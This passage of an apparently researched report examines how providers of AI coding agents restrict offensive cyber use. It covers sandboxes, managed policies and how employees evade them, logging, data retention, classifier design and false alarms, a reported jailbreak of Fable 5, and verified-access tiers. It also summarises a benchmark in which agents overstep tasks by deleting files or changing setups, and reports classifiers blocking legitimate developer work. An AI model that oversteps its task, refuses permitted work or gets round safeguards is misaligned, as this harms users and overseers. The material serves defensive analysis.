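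Codex's sandbox blocks network access by default. A user who turns access on can add a filter that allows only listed domains and, unless the user changes the setting, blocks private network addresses. This could stop a hijacked agent from reaching other machines in the same office.

All of these controls protect the user, so the user can change most of them. Codex has a documented mode with no sandbox and no approvals, and Claude Code has one that skips the permission prompts. Developers can have good reasons to use these modes, for example when the agent already runs in a disposable container. An attacker can use them too, but might prefer to keep the sandbox because it protects the attacker's own files from the agent's mistakes. The sandbox does not protect a victim whose network address the attacker has approved.

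### When the user does not control the machine

The same controls can restrain a malicious user on a computer that someone else administers. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes policies that override almost all of a developer's own choices. A company can use them to disable the mode that skips permission prompts, forbid access to particular files and restrict network access.

How easily an employee can evade the policy depends on how the company delivers it. Claude Code can fetch it from Anthropic's servers when an employee signs in, but Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer that the company doesn't manage, an employee can get around the policy without administrator rights. Anthropic advises installing the policy on managed devices, where the operating system can prevent the user from editing it. A new installation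 may also start work before it has received the policy, so administrators can require Claude Code to exit if it can't fetch the policy.

Employers can also collect activity logs. Niemi, writing for the security company Elastic, lists five types of event that Claude Code can export: requests to the model, tool results, approval decisions, prompts and errors. Each event includes the user's identity. But employers have to turn this export on, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that by default it omits the text of prompts and the details of tool calls. With those defaults, an employer could learn when someone's agent ran a shell command, but not which command it ran. Administrators can turn on the missing details and lock the address that receives the logs so that developers can't redirect them.

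Codex's logs are also off by default and leave out prompt text, which OpenAI notes can contain source code and sensitive data. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* found that Codex running on an employee's computer did not appear in OpenAI's Compliance API, which companies use to collect records of their staff's use. Employers could turn on Codex's own logs through a managed configuration, but users could still change settings during a session. For some settings, including the automatic reviewer's policy, OpenAI has stricter managed requirements that override the user's settings. For its own staff, OpenAI combines managed configuration and network policies with logs that let it audit what an agent did, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

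These measures could catch an employee who attacks someone from work or an intruder who takes over a developer's computer, but they do not cover an employee's personal laptop. As far as public accounts show, none of the known live operations involved employees misusing an agent on a computer their employer had locked down, so these measures would probably have prevented few of them.

Providers have more power over agents they host. In the cloud version of Codex, the agent works in a container that OpenAI manages. During setup, the container can use the internet to install software. OpenAI then removes any passwords and keys the user supplied for setup, and the agent starts work offline. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that users can reopen the connection, fully or for chosen domains, so the offline default will not stop a determined attacker either. But the provider can observe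 what a hosted machine does and shut it down, and the user can't remove any monitoring the provider installs.

An attacker can avoid this by running the agent locally. Hosting would limit misuse much more if providers reserved their riskiest capabilities for machines that they or a vetted organisation controlled. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic does something similar for verified security teams by requiring organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic for the two higher levels of access.

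Hosted agents can also run outside an employer's controls. A Claude Code session on Anthropic's servers doesn't read the policy installed on the employee's computer. For such sessions, Anthropic advises companies to deliver a policy from its servers as well.

### Narrower tools for overstepping agents

Harness makers can also restrict an agent by giving it less powerful tools. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October on agents that overstep. Its benchmark contains ordinary programming tasks and no malicious users, so it does not measure how well a tool resists an attacker.

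The benchmark has about 7,400 tasks from 115 real software projects. In each task, an agent has to either write a missing function, change the project by adding, moving or deleting something, or run and test existing code. The researchers counted 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including changes to unrelated files, unrequested deletions and unnecessary changes to the computer's setup. They detected seven kinds by comparing files before and after the task. For the other four, they used a language model to check the agent's logs. Its results matched those of human annotators between 72% and 96.5% of the time, depending on the measure.

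The tests covered three open-source harnesses (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen coding model, as well as Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have since replaced the leading models among these, so the rates describe older agents.

When asked to run or test code, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup, such as installing packages, in 53% of cases. Claude Code did so in 28% of cases and created unrequested files in 79%. The benchmark's averages give a leftover test script the same weight as a deleted file, which can do far more harm.

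The agents failed the file-reading measure in up to 98.5% of cases, but this counts both skipping a necessary file and opening an unnecessary one. The paper's summary reports that agents altered the user's input in 50.5% of cases, while the full results go up to 59.33%. Both input-alteration figures come from tasks where the agent had to write a function. The code was supposed to change, so the researchers compared only the function's written description. Altering someone's documentation without being asked is a much smaller fault than rewriting working code.

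The researchers then tried to reduce the misbehaviour. They wrote rules for the agents to follow, and separately built five narrow tools, such as one that edits a single function and leaves the rest of the file alone. Their full system, CODE-KIT, uses another model to select only the rules and tools that a task needs. These are the average misbehaviour rates with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Set-up | smolagents | OpenHands |
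|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 12.77% | 18.19% |
| Written rules only | 13.02% | 17.04% |
| All five narrow tools | 10.54% | 15.79% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.11% | 12.31% |

CODE-KIT cut the average rate by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. The reduction was smaller in OpenHands partly because the agent could still use its general file editor and shell instead. Do and colleagues conclude that a harness needs to enforce a task's permissions across every tool. Written rules barely helped, which is a reason not to rely on an instruction file as a safeguard.

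On a company-managed machine, that would limit a malicious employee as well as a careless agent, but an attacker who controls the harness can give the agent a shell.

### Data retention and its exemptions

People who run agents on their own machines can switch off most local controls, so investigators depend heavily on the provider's records, including the prompts and outputs it stores for a period. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider discards each request after processing it. Automated checks can still examine the request as it arrives, but nobody can review it later.

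The privacy case for zero data retention is especially strong with coding agents, which may send a company's source code to the provider every round, along with any customer records or passwords in the same files. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that mandatory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve. Retention also creates work, because a business has to notify its customers and revise contracts when another company starts holding its data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt Anthropic's strongest models for such reasons.

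Attackers can divide an operation into requests that look harmless one at a time, as GTG-1002 did. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this tactic as a reason for keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. Stored data can also reveal someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping one will get through. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

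A 30-day retention period is short for an investigation. In February 2026, Cisco Talos reported VoidLink victims dating from the previous September. A provider with 30-day retention would still have had the sessions behind an intrusion that old only if something had raised suspicion at the time. With zero retention, it might not have kept even the suspicious sessions.

These exemptions are for organisations, and Anthropic already retains data from ordinary consumer subscriptions. The greater danger is an insider at an exempt company, or someone who has stolen its credentials, because their requests would not be retained either.

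OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed ways to search for patterns across sessions without holding the data themselves. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic announced a similar system within weeks.

Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers with encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity and can decide whether to act against the account, but OpenAI's staff never see the content. The customer gets the full alert and can share more with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

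Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems check a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must therefore provide the staff to review alerts.

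That arrangement suits a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief and is best placed to recognise unusual activity. It works much less well if the customer is the attacker, because the alert would warn the suspect, who would also control the evidence. In principle, OpenAI's version handles this better, since the company itself receives at least a limited signal. Under either version, a provider that wanted to read the sessions months later could do so only if the customer had kept them and either cooperated or was ordered by a court to hand them over.

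OpenAI planned to begin introducing its system in September 2026, and Anthropic planned to phase in its own from that autumn. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers could use its Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. CX Today's headline about a dropped requirement overstates the change, because 30-day retention remained the default. Anthropic's automated blocking and enforcement still applied to exempt customers.

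### When one tool uses several companies' models

A development environment can offer models from several providers. An early version of Trae, for example, included models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a user plans an attack with one company's model and writes the code with another's, each provider receives only part of the work. The tool maker may be the only company that could connect the parts.

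Providers already push some responsibility onto the companies that build on their models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* asks those companies to attach an identifier to each end user. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend that user after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole company's access, which gives tool makers a strong commercial reason to tell their users apart. But giving OpenAI an identifier doesn't let Anthropic know that the same person is also using Claude.

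OpenAI also expects developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each tool call against the approved scope, pause for human approval when a change is high-risk or ambiguous, keep audit logs, and stop the agent if no review is possible. This is good advice for a tool maker that wants to prevent misuse, but a user who builds a private harness can ignore it. OpenAI's safeguards for direct API access also differ from those in Codex.

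Anthropic applies its retention rules to its most capable models wherever customers use them, including through other companies' clouds. But some products built on Claude can offer zero retention to their own business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. A tool maker's contract can therefore affect whether a session leaves a record for investigators.

A coding tool may also reach the model through a cloud company. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* required customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let Amazon's cloud service retain their data and share it with the model's provider. Anthropic has since said that data retained through Amazon Bedrock stays in AWS. The practice may have changed, but either way an investigator may need records from the tool maker, the cloud company and the provider to reconstruct one session.

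Tool makers' public statements about these arrangements have focused on privacy. Cognition and Factory, both makers of coding agents, endorsed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in Anthropic's announcement because it would protect their customers' code and data. Neither mentioned customers who might attack someone else, but they were commenting on a privacy feature, so the omission is weak evidence of how seriously they take misuse.

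It would be reasonable to hold a provider responsible for what its model agrees to do, and a tool maker responsible for knowing its users and for connecting the parts of a job that only it can connect. In practice, blame can be hard to assign. In the VoidLink case, the model behind TRAE is still unknown, so the public can't tell which provider's safeguards failed.

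## How do providers detect and block offensive use?

Providers run their checks on their own servers, so an attacker who controls the harness cannot switch them off. Anthropic and OpenAI have published fairly detailed accounts of their checks, which are similar in design. Both companies train their models to refuse, run separate classifiers on the conversation, interrupt responses that the classifiers flag, look for patterns in past activity, and restrict or ban accounts. Google also reserves its most cyber-capable configuration for a separate access tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, but this controls who gets the capability rather than how Google checks everyone else's requests.

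### How a request passes through the checks

The first safeguard is the model's training, which should lead it to help a developer find out why a website accepts expired passwords but refuse a request for a password stealer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the prompts came from attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so the older model's score makes it look weaker than it was in ordinary use. Other safeguards still have to stop the 8.5% of these attacks that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse.

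The next safeguard is the classifier, which is usually much smaller than the main model. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and to Opus 5 and 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers cover everything the model reads, including files, saved memory and web search results. Text the developer never typed can therefore trigger a block, which is a particular problem for coding agents, which read many files.

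OpenAI uses two tiers of automated checks. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity or biology. If it is, a slower model called a safety reasoner assigns the response to one of OpenAI's risk categories and blocks it if the risk is too high. The developer's question about expired passwords would probably reach the second tier and pass.

Both companies also monitor the main model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In some higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, a classifier checks them for patterns that tend to precede harmful output. If it finds one, the system pauses the response while a separate check examines the content, then blocks the response or lets it continue. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar system for Claude Opus 5, in which a probe reads the activations on every request and sends anything suspicious to a second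 check.

### Prohibited use, dual use and the safety margin

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 were meant to block. It divides security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing malware, running command-and-control servers, moving stolen data out of a network, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
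| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, lateral movement | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

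Anthropic judges that prohibited activities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for avoiding detection. High-risk dual-use work is part of a security professional's normal job, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, defenders could apply to have blocks on high-risk dual-use work lifted, but the same application could not lift blocks on prohibited work.

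The prohibited category covers much of the misuse that Anthropic has found, since most of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude to develop malware. Banning malware development also hinders defenders relatively little. Blocking lateral movement hinders them more, because penetration testers need the technique, and it prevents less misuse, because few of the banned accounts had used Claude for it.

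No classifier can sort requests into these categories perfectly. If a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and dangerous requests usually score above 70 but sometimes only 55, the provider can catch more of them by blocking everything above 50. This also blocks harmless requests that score between 50 and 70. Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking a safety margin. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also protects against some jailbreaks, because one that gets only slightly past the classifier is likely to unlock something harmless.

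Anthropic made the classifiers even stricter soon after launching Fable 5. It released the model on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted users. Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

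According to Anthropic, less capable models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found during Amazon's tests. The company had an obvious interest in describing the bypass as minor. But if it was minor, the fix gave developers more false positives in order to close a gap that was of little use to attackers.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If it adds nothing to those abilities, the rating starts at 0 regardless of the other factors. An agreed scale could help companies and governments decide when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify blocking more legitimate work.

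### Switching to a weaker model

A provider can refuse a flagged request, but both companies have also had a weaker model answer instead. Under Anthropic's current rules, which cover Fable 5.2, a flagged cybersecurity request in Claude Code goes to Opus 4.8 by default. The user gets a notice, and the answer carries the name of the model that produced it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Even then, the original request may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation.

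Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same fallback in Opus 5 and 5.5 for requests such as generating exploits or penetration testing. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use Anthropic's API directly have to set up the fallback themselves.

The case for switching to a weaker model is that the safeguards are meant to withhold what only the strongest models can do. A legitimate user still gets some help, and an attacker gets nothing that was not already available. This works only if the weaker model is reasonably safe, because older models can do serious damage, as in the break-ins recorded in the OALABS logs. The fallback therefore depends heavily on Opus 4.8's own safeguards, which may also block the request.

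Early in 2026, Codex switched high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool notified users of the switch. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead held the response while an additional check ran. The user could wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but Codex would not switch to Luna without asking.

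Visible notices matter because a developer who doesn't know about a switch to a weaker model may blame the model, or trust an answer that the stronger one would have improved. Anthropic learned this in June from a different restriction. It had limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling affected users. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it apologised and made the limits visible (Fortune, 2026).

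### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 coding sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier flags 95% of the malicious sessions and 0.5% of the legitimate ones.

- It catches 0.95 × 100 = 95 malicious sessions.
- It also flags 0.005 × 999,900, or about 5,000 legitimate sessions.
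- The share of alarms that are correct is 95 ÷ 5,095, or about 1.9%.

More than 98% of the flagged users have done nothing wrong, because legitimate sessions outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one. At that ratio, a tiny false-positive rate on legitimate sessions produces far more alarms than a high detection rate on malicious ones.

The next table shows the effect of changing the provider's design. The wider margin catches 99% of malicious sessions but also flags 2% of legitimate ones. The narrower rule catches 80% and flags 0.1%. The second check examines only sessions flagged by the first, and upholds the flag on 95% of the malicious ones and 5% of the legitimate ones.

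| Design | Malicious sessions caught | Legitimate sessions flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Wider safety margin | 99 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Narrower rule | 80 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| Original classifier and second check | 90 | about 250 | 27% |
| Narrower rule and second check | 76 | about 50 | 60% |

The wider margin catches four more attackers but raises about 15,000 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile if each attack might be catastrophic and each false alarm only moves a user to a slightly weaker model, but 15,000 would be far too many if each one led to a ban.

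The second check does much better than the narrower rule here. It examines only about 5,100 sessions, so the provider can use a slower, more capable model. But the calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag harmless bug reports for containing the word "exploit", the second will clear far fewer false alarms than the table shows. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike.

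In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that any user could ask it to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic continued to block searches for flaws in compiled programs. The distinction is sensible because a company usually has the source code of its own software, while an attacker often has only the compiled program. However, attackers can also read the source code of open-source software. The same rule applied to Fable 5.1 from September.

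### Complaints from developers

False positives became a public issue for Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* cites The Register's count of more than 30 reports on Claude Code's GitHub page that month about Anthropic's checks flagging harmless work. The flagged work included Russian-language prompts and material for cybersecurity classes. Some users complained that the checks ignored exemptions Anthropic had already approved. Thirty reports are few for such a widely used tool, but most people who are blocked probably never file one, so the reports help identify the kinds of work affected but can't be used to estimate how often it was blocked.

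*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a request that was blocked as "violative cyber content" despite having no obvious connection to an attack. Helton had asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in the options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes to code. Helton applied for verified access and got it within days, then found that Claude would write ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay, even though the approval excluded it. This is only one user's experience, but a harmless request was blocked and a prohibited one was allowed, which suggests that a strict classifier is not necessarily accurate.

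The complaints grew after Fable 5 launched in June. Anthropic had warned at launch that the safeguards were stricter than it would like, and security researchers soon reported blocks on harmless tasks, according to SC Media. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that requests containing terms central to routine defensive work, such as "CVEs" (entries in a public catalogue of known flaws), often went to Opus 4.8.

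Codex users had similar problems. In July, Vaughan (2026) described legitimate development work that OpenAI's classifier had blocked, and found that the false positives clustered around particular kinds of development. One would expect this if the classifier reacts more to the subject of a request than to the user's purpose. The clustering also means the average false positive rate across all users can look low while a few groups of developers are constantly blocked.

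Anthropic responded partly by adjusting the classifiers. In its September system card, it reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. For Opus 5 and 5.5, it also considers signals of how trustworthy an account is, which could mean fewer blocks for established users but gives new users less benefit of the doubt. Anthropic does not charge for a cybersecurity request that it blocks before the model produces any output.

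OpenAI has changed its approach between models. Early in the year it planned to move mostly from account-level checks to checks on individual requests, so that fewer developers would need verified access. The GPT-5.6 rules still included account-level checks, but these mainly caused delays, whereas the earlier ones had moved an account to a weaker model. In September OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would at first create more friction than it wanted and might slow or stop work that didn't appear related to cybersecurity.

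### What the published rates measure

The best-known figure comes from the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic reported that the model fell back to a weaker one in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. The practitioner in SecurityBrief treated it as a false-positive rate and found the true rate "significantly" higher in testing. The two results are compatible because a security team sends far more requests about flaws and exploits than the average user.

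Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean blocking a use that the classifier was not intended to block. Stopping an authorised penetration tester from writing an exploit does not count as one, because the classifier has worked as designed, even though the tester was doing nothing wrong. A classifier could therefore have a low false-positive rate and still make a product almost useless to penetration testers.

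OpenAI's system card gives a better idea of how much safeguards restrict legitimate work. With its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real, and 7.4% of cyber red-teaming tasks. For verified users with looser safeguards, it completed 92% and 76.9%. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the safeguards, not a lack of ability. However, these figures cover the work that OpenAI most wants to restrict, so they don't show how often an ordinary web developer gets blocked.

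Under its billing rules, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks over biology, AI development or attempts to copy its models. It explains that its false-positive rates were lowest in those categories as of September. Its cybersecurity classifiers must therefore wrongly flag requests more often, but the rules contain no figures for the difference.

None of these figures measures the share of legitimate coding sessions that a cybersecurity classifier flags, which is what the 0.5% in the example represents. The refusal tests in system cards do not measure it either, because Anthropic ran its test of permitted requests in Claude Code without classifiers. OpenAI tests its monitors, but on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline conversations from real traffic, so the error rate would probably be much higher than in everyday use. To estimate the everyday rate, a provider would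 need to take a random sample of sessions and have people judge which blocks were mistaken, and people would disagree about many of them.

### Judging the whole session

Attackers can split an operation into harmless-looking requests, as GTG-1002 did. Compressing a folder is routine, but it can be a step in data theft if the agent has just logged in to a stranger's server with a stolen password. In its threat model for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assumes that users may combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

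Reviewing activity over a longer period also exposes persistent attackers, whom no single check is likely to stop. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that Fable 5's protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades", which would slow attackers but probably not stop those with time and resources.

Context from earlier in a session can also make a request look much less suspicious, as when a developer asks to reproduce a reported flaw after working on a fix and a test for it. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, reducing false positives is one of Anthropic's reasons for its 30-day retention rule.

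One drawback of stopping harm before it happens is delay, because the provider has to hold back a response while it examines the conversation. Long agent sessions contain a lot to examine, and even a short pause at each round adds up when an agent makes hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI warned that its additional checks on GPT-5.6 could slow responses. If an account made too many potentially risky requests, the checks could temporarily apply to everything it sent to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security.

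Providers can instead let the agent work while the check runs. OpenAI does this with a separate monitor that looks for agents exceeding their users' instructions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. For misuse, this kind of check is better suited to stopping the rest of an attack than to preventing the first step.

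Comparing sessions over time also reduces privacy, because it requires stored data. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI applies extra blocks to individual requests, so a single suspicious request may produce an error. Forrester adds that safety monitoring and possible government visibility have become "adjacent concepts", because Anthropic's 30-day window matches one in a White House executive order. That order concerns sharing models with the government before release, not customers' conversations, so the connection is loose. Businesses still have reason to ask who else could obtain the records, since a provider can only be compelled to hand over data it has.

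### Action against the account

Attackers can send another request after one is blocked, so providers also act against accounts. OpenAI's monitoring systems send accounts that pass a risk threshold to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. The company may then add monitoring, block more kinds of requests, ask the user to apply for verified access, restrict the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

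One of the milder measures is a second, stricter refusal boundary, which OpenAI trained into GPT-6 Astra and can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. The model then refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally help with. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the main safeguards for the launch. The stricter boundary lets the company act on suspicion without cutting off a user who may be innocent, which makes sense when most alarms are false.

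Customers who think OpenAI was wrong to suspend their API access can contact support if they need it back before a seven-day period ends. A company whose product depends on the model may not be able to wait that long.

Anthropic used what it learned from the 832 accounts it had banned to update the classifiers it uses to block misuse in real time. However, attackers can do serious harm before they are banned. The hacktivist GTG-50029's campaign lasted a month and ran on stolen API keys, so banning the account behind a key would have meant banning the victim of the theft.

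Repeated flags are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, but weaker than they would be if false alarms were random. People who test systems, analyse malware or teach security for a living trigger false alarms repeatedly. Their accounts can look much like an attacker's, and more data on the same behaviour may not distinguish the two. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and gives this problem as its reason for expanding verified access.

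## How do verified defenders get access to blocked capabilities?

A penetration tester and a criminal can send an agent the same request, so providers now base some decisions partly on who is asking. Under verified access, a provider checks an applicant's identity and work, then loosens some safeguards on that applicant's account. The check can cover facts that a classifier can't determine from a prompt, such as whether the applicant works for a registered security firm, who approves the firm's tests, and how well the firm protects its logins.

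A request from a verified user is more likely to be honest, though verification doesn't prove that it is. Attackers are probably rarer among people who have shown identification and described their jobs than among anonymous users who ask for exploits. Verified users also have more to lose if they misuse access, because the provider knows whom to report.

A provider usually verifies a user once, but permission to test applies only to particular systems. A tester hired by one bank has no right to attack another. Because verifying a user doesn't show that they have permission to test a given system, the provider still relies on the user's promises and its own monitoring.

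### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic introduced its programme in April 2026 with a single level of access. In a September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one customer that it would no longer block dual-use work such as basic penetration testing by default. The approval covered one organisation account, and other accounts in the same company had to apply separately.

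On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers to replace the single level. All three include recent Opus and Sonnet models and Mythos, the less restricted counterpart of Fable.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, and research into the most severe techniques |
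| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Security requirements | Multi-factor login, and API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The Red Team requirements, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
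| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

A phishing-resistant login uses something like a hardware key, which will not work on a fake website. Defense Access will require this kind of login too from 15 December 2026. It will also stop accepting API keys, which work for anyone who copies them. Anthropic recommends replacing them with a system in which a program proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential.

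Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to need only Defense Access, because they mainly respond to attacks and fix flaws. Running such infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, the highest tier. Applicants have to show that they have authority to test these systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

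Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything the user says is malicious. The list is not exhaustive. Under the July rules, verification could not unlock malware development, but Red Team Access now permits "offensive tool development", some of which is hard to distinguish from writing malware. Anthropic has evidently become more willing to let a verified user's identity outweigh the nature of the request.

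Approval usually takes effect only after an administrator assigns the access to particular staff or workspaces. On the two higher tiers, every administrator in Anthropic's developer console counts towards the user limit, and exceeding that limit suspends access for the whole organisation. Coding tools built on Claude can offer the two lower tiers if they support the programme. Approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks on permitted work. Anthropic attributes these to safeguards it is still refining.

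### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Verified users could do higher-risk security work with fewer interruptions, and teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* describes the three levels of access available by May: the ordinary GPT-5.5; the same model with fewer classifier blocks, for verified defenders; and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for people protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test of cyber skill. A fuller version, released in June, scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

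In August, OpenAI reorganised verified access into two tiers under the name Daybreak, which it already used for its security products. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised penetration testing, exploit development and similar work.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test that shows why OpenAI needed Red as well as Blue. When given requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits together, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue had removed the separate checks around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's own training still made it refuse almost everything in the test. OpenAI got past those refusals by training another model. Since Blue isn't meant for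 the work in this test, defenders can learn little from the 2.0% about how well it handles malware analysis.

The arrangement has since become more complicated. OpenAI listed these settings at the end of November:

| Models | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
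| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Someone with only Blue approval gets looser safeguards on older models but not on the newest ones. Anthropic's lowest tier, by contrast, includes its strongest model but restricts the kinds of work users can do with it.

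After OpenAI approves an organisation for Daybreak, an administrator still has to enable access for chosen staff or projects. In the Codex app, the user then has to turn on a setting that is off by default, and API requests need a similar setting. A tester who forgets this gets the same refusals as everyone else. The extra steps help a company keep the looser safeguards out of products it offers to customers, where OpenAI forbids them, and away from staff who don't need them.

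### Three applicants

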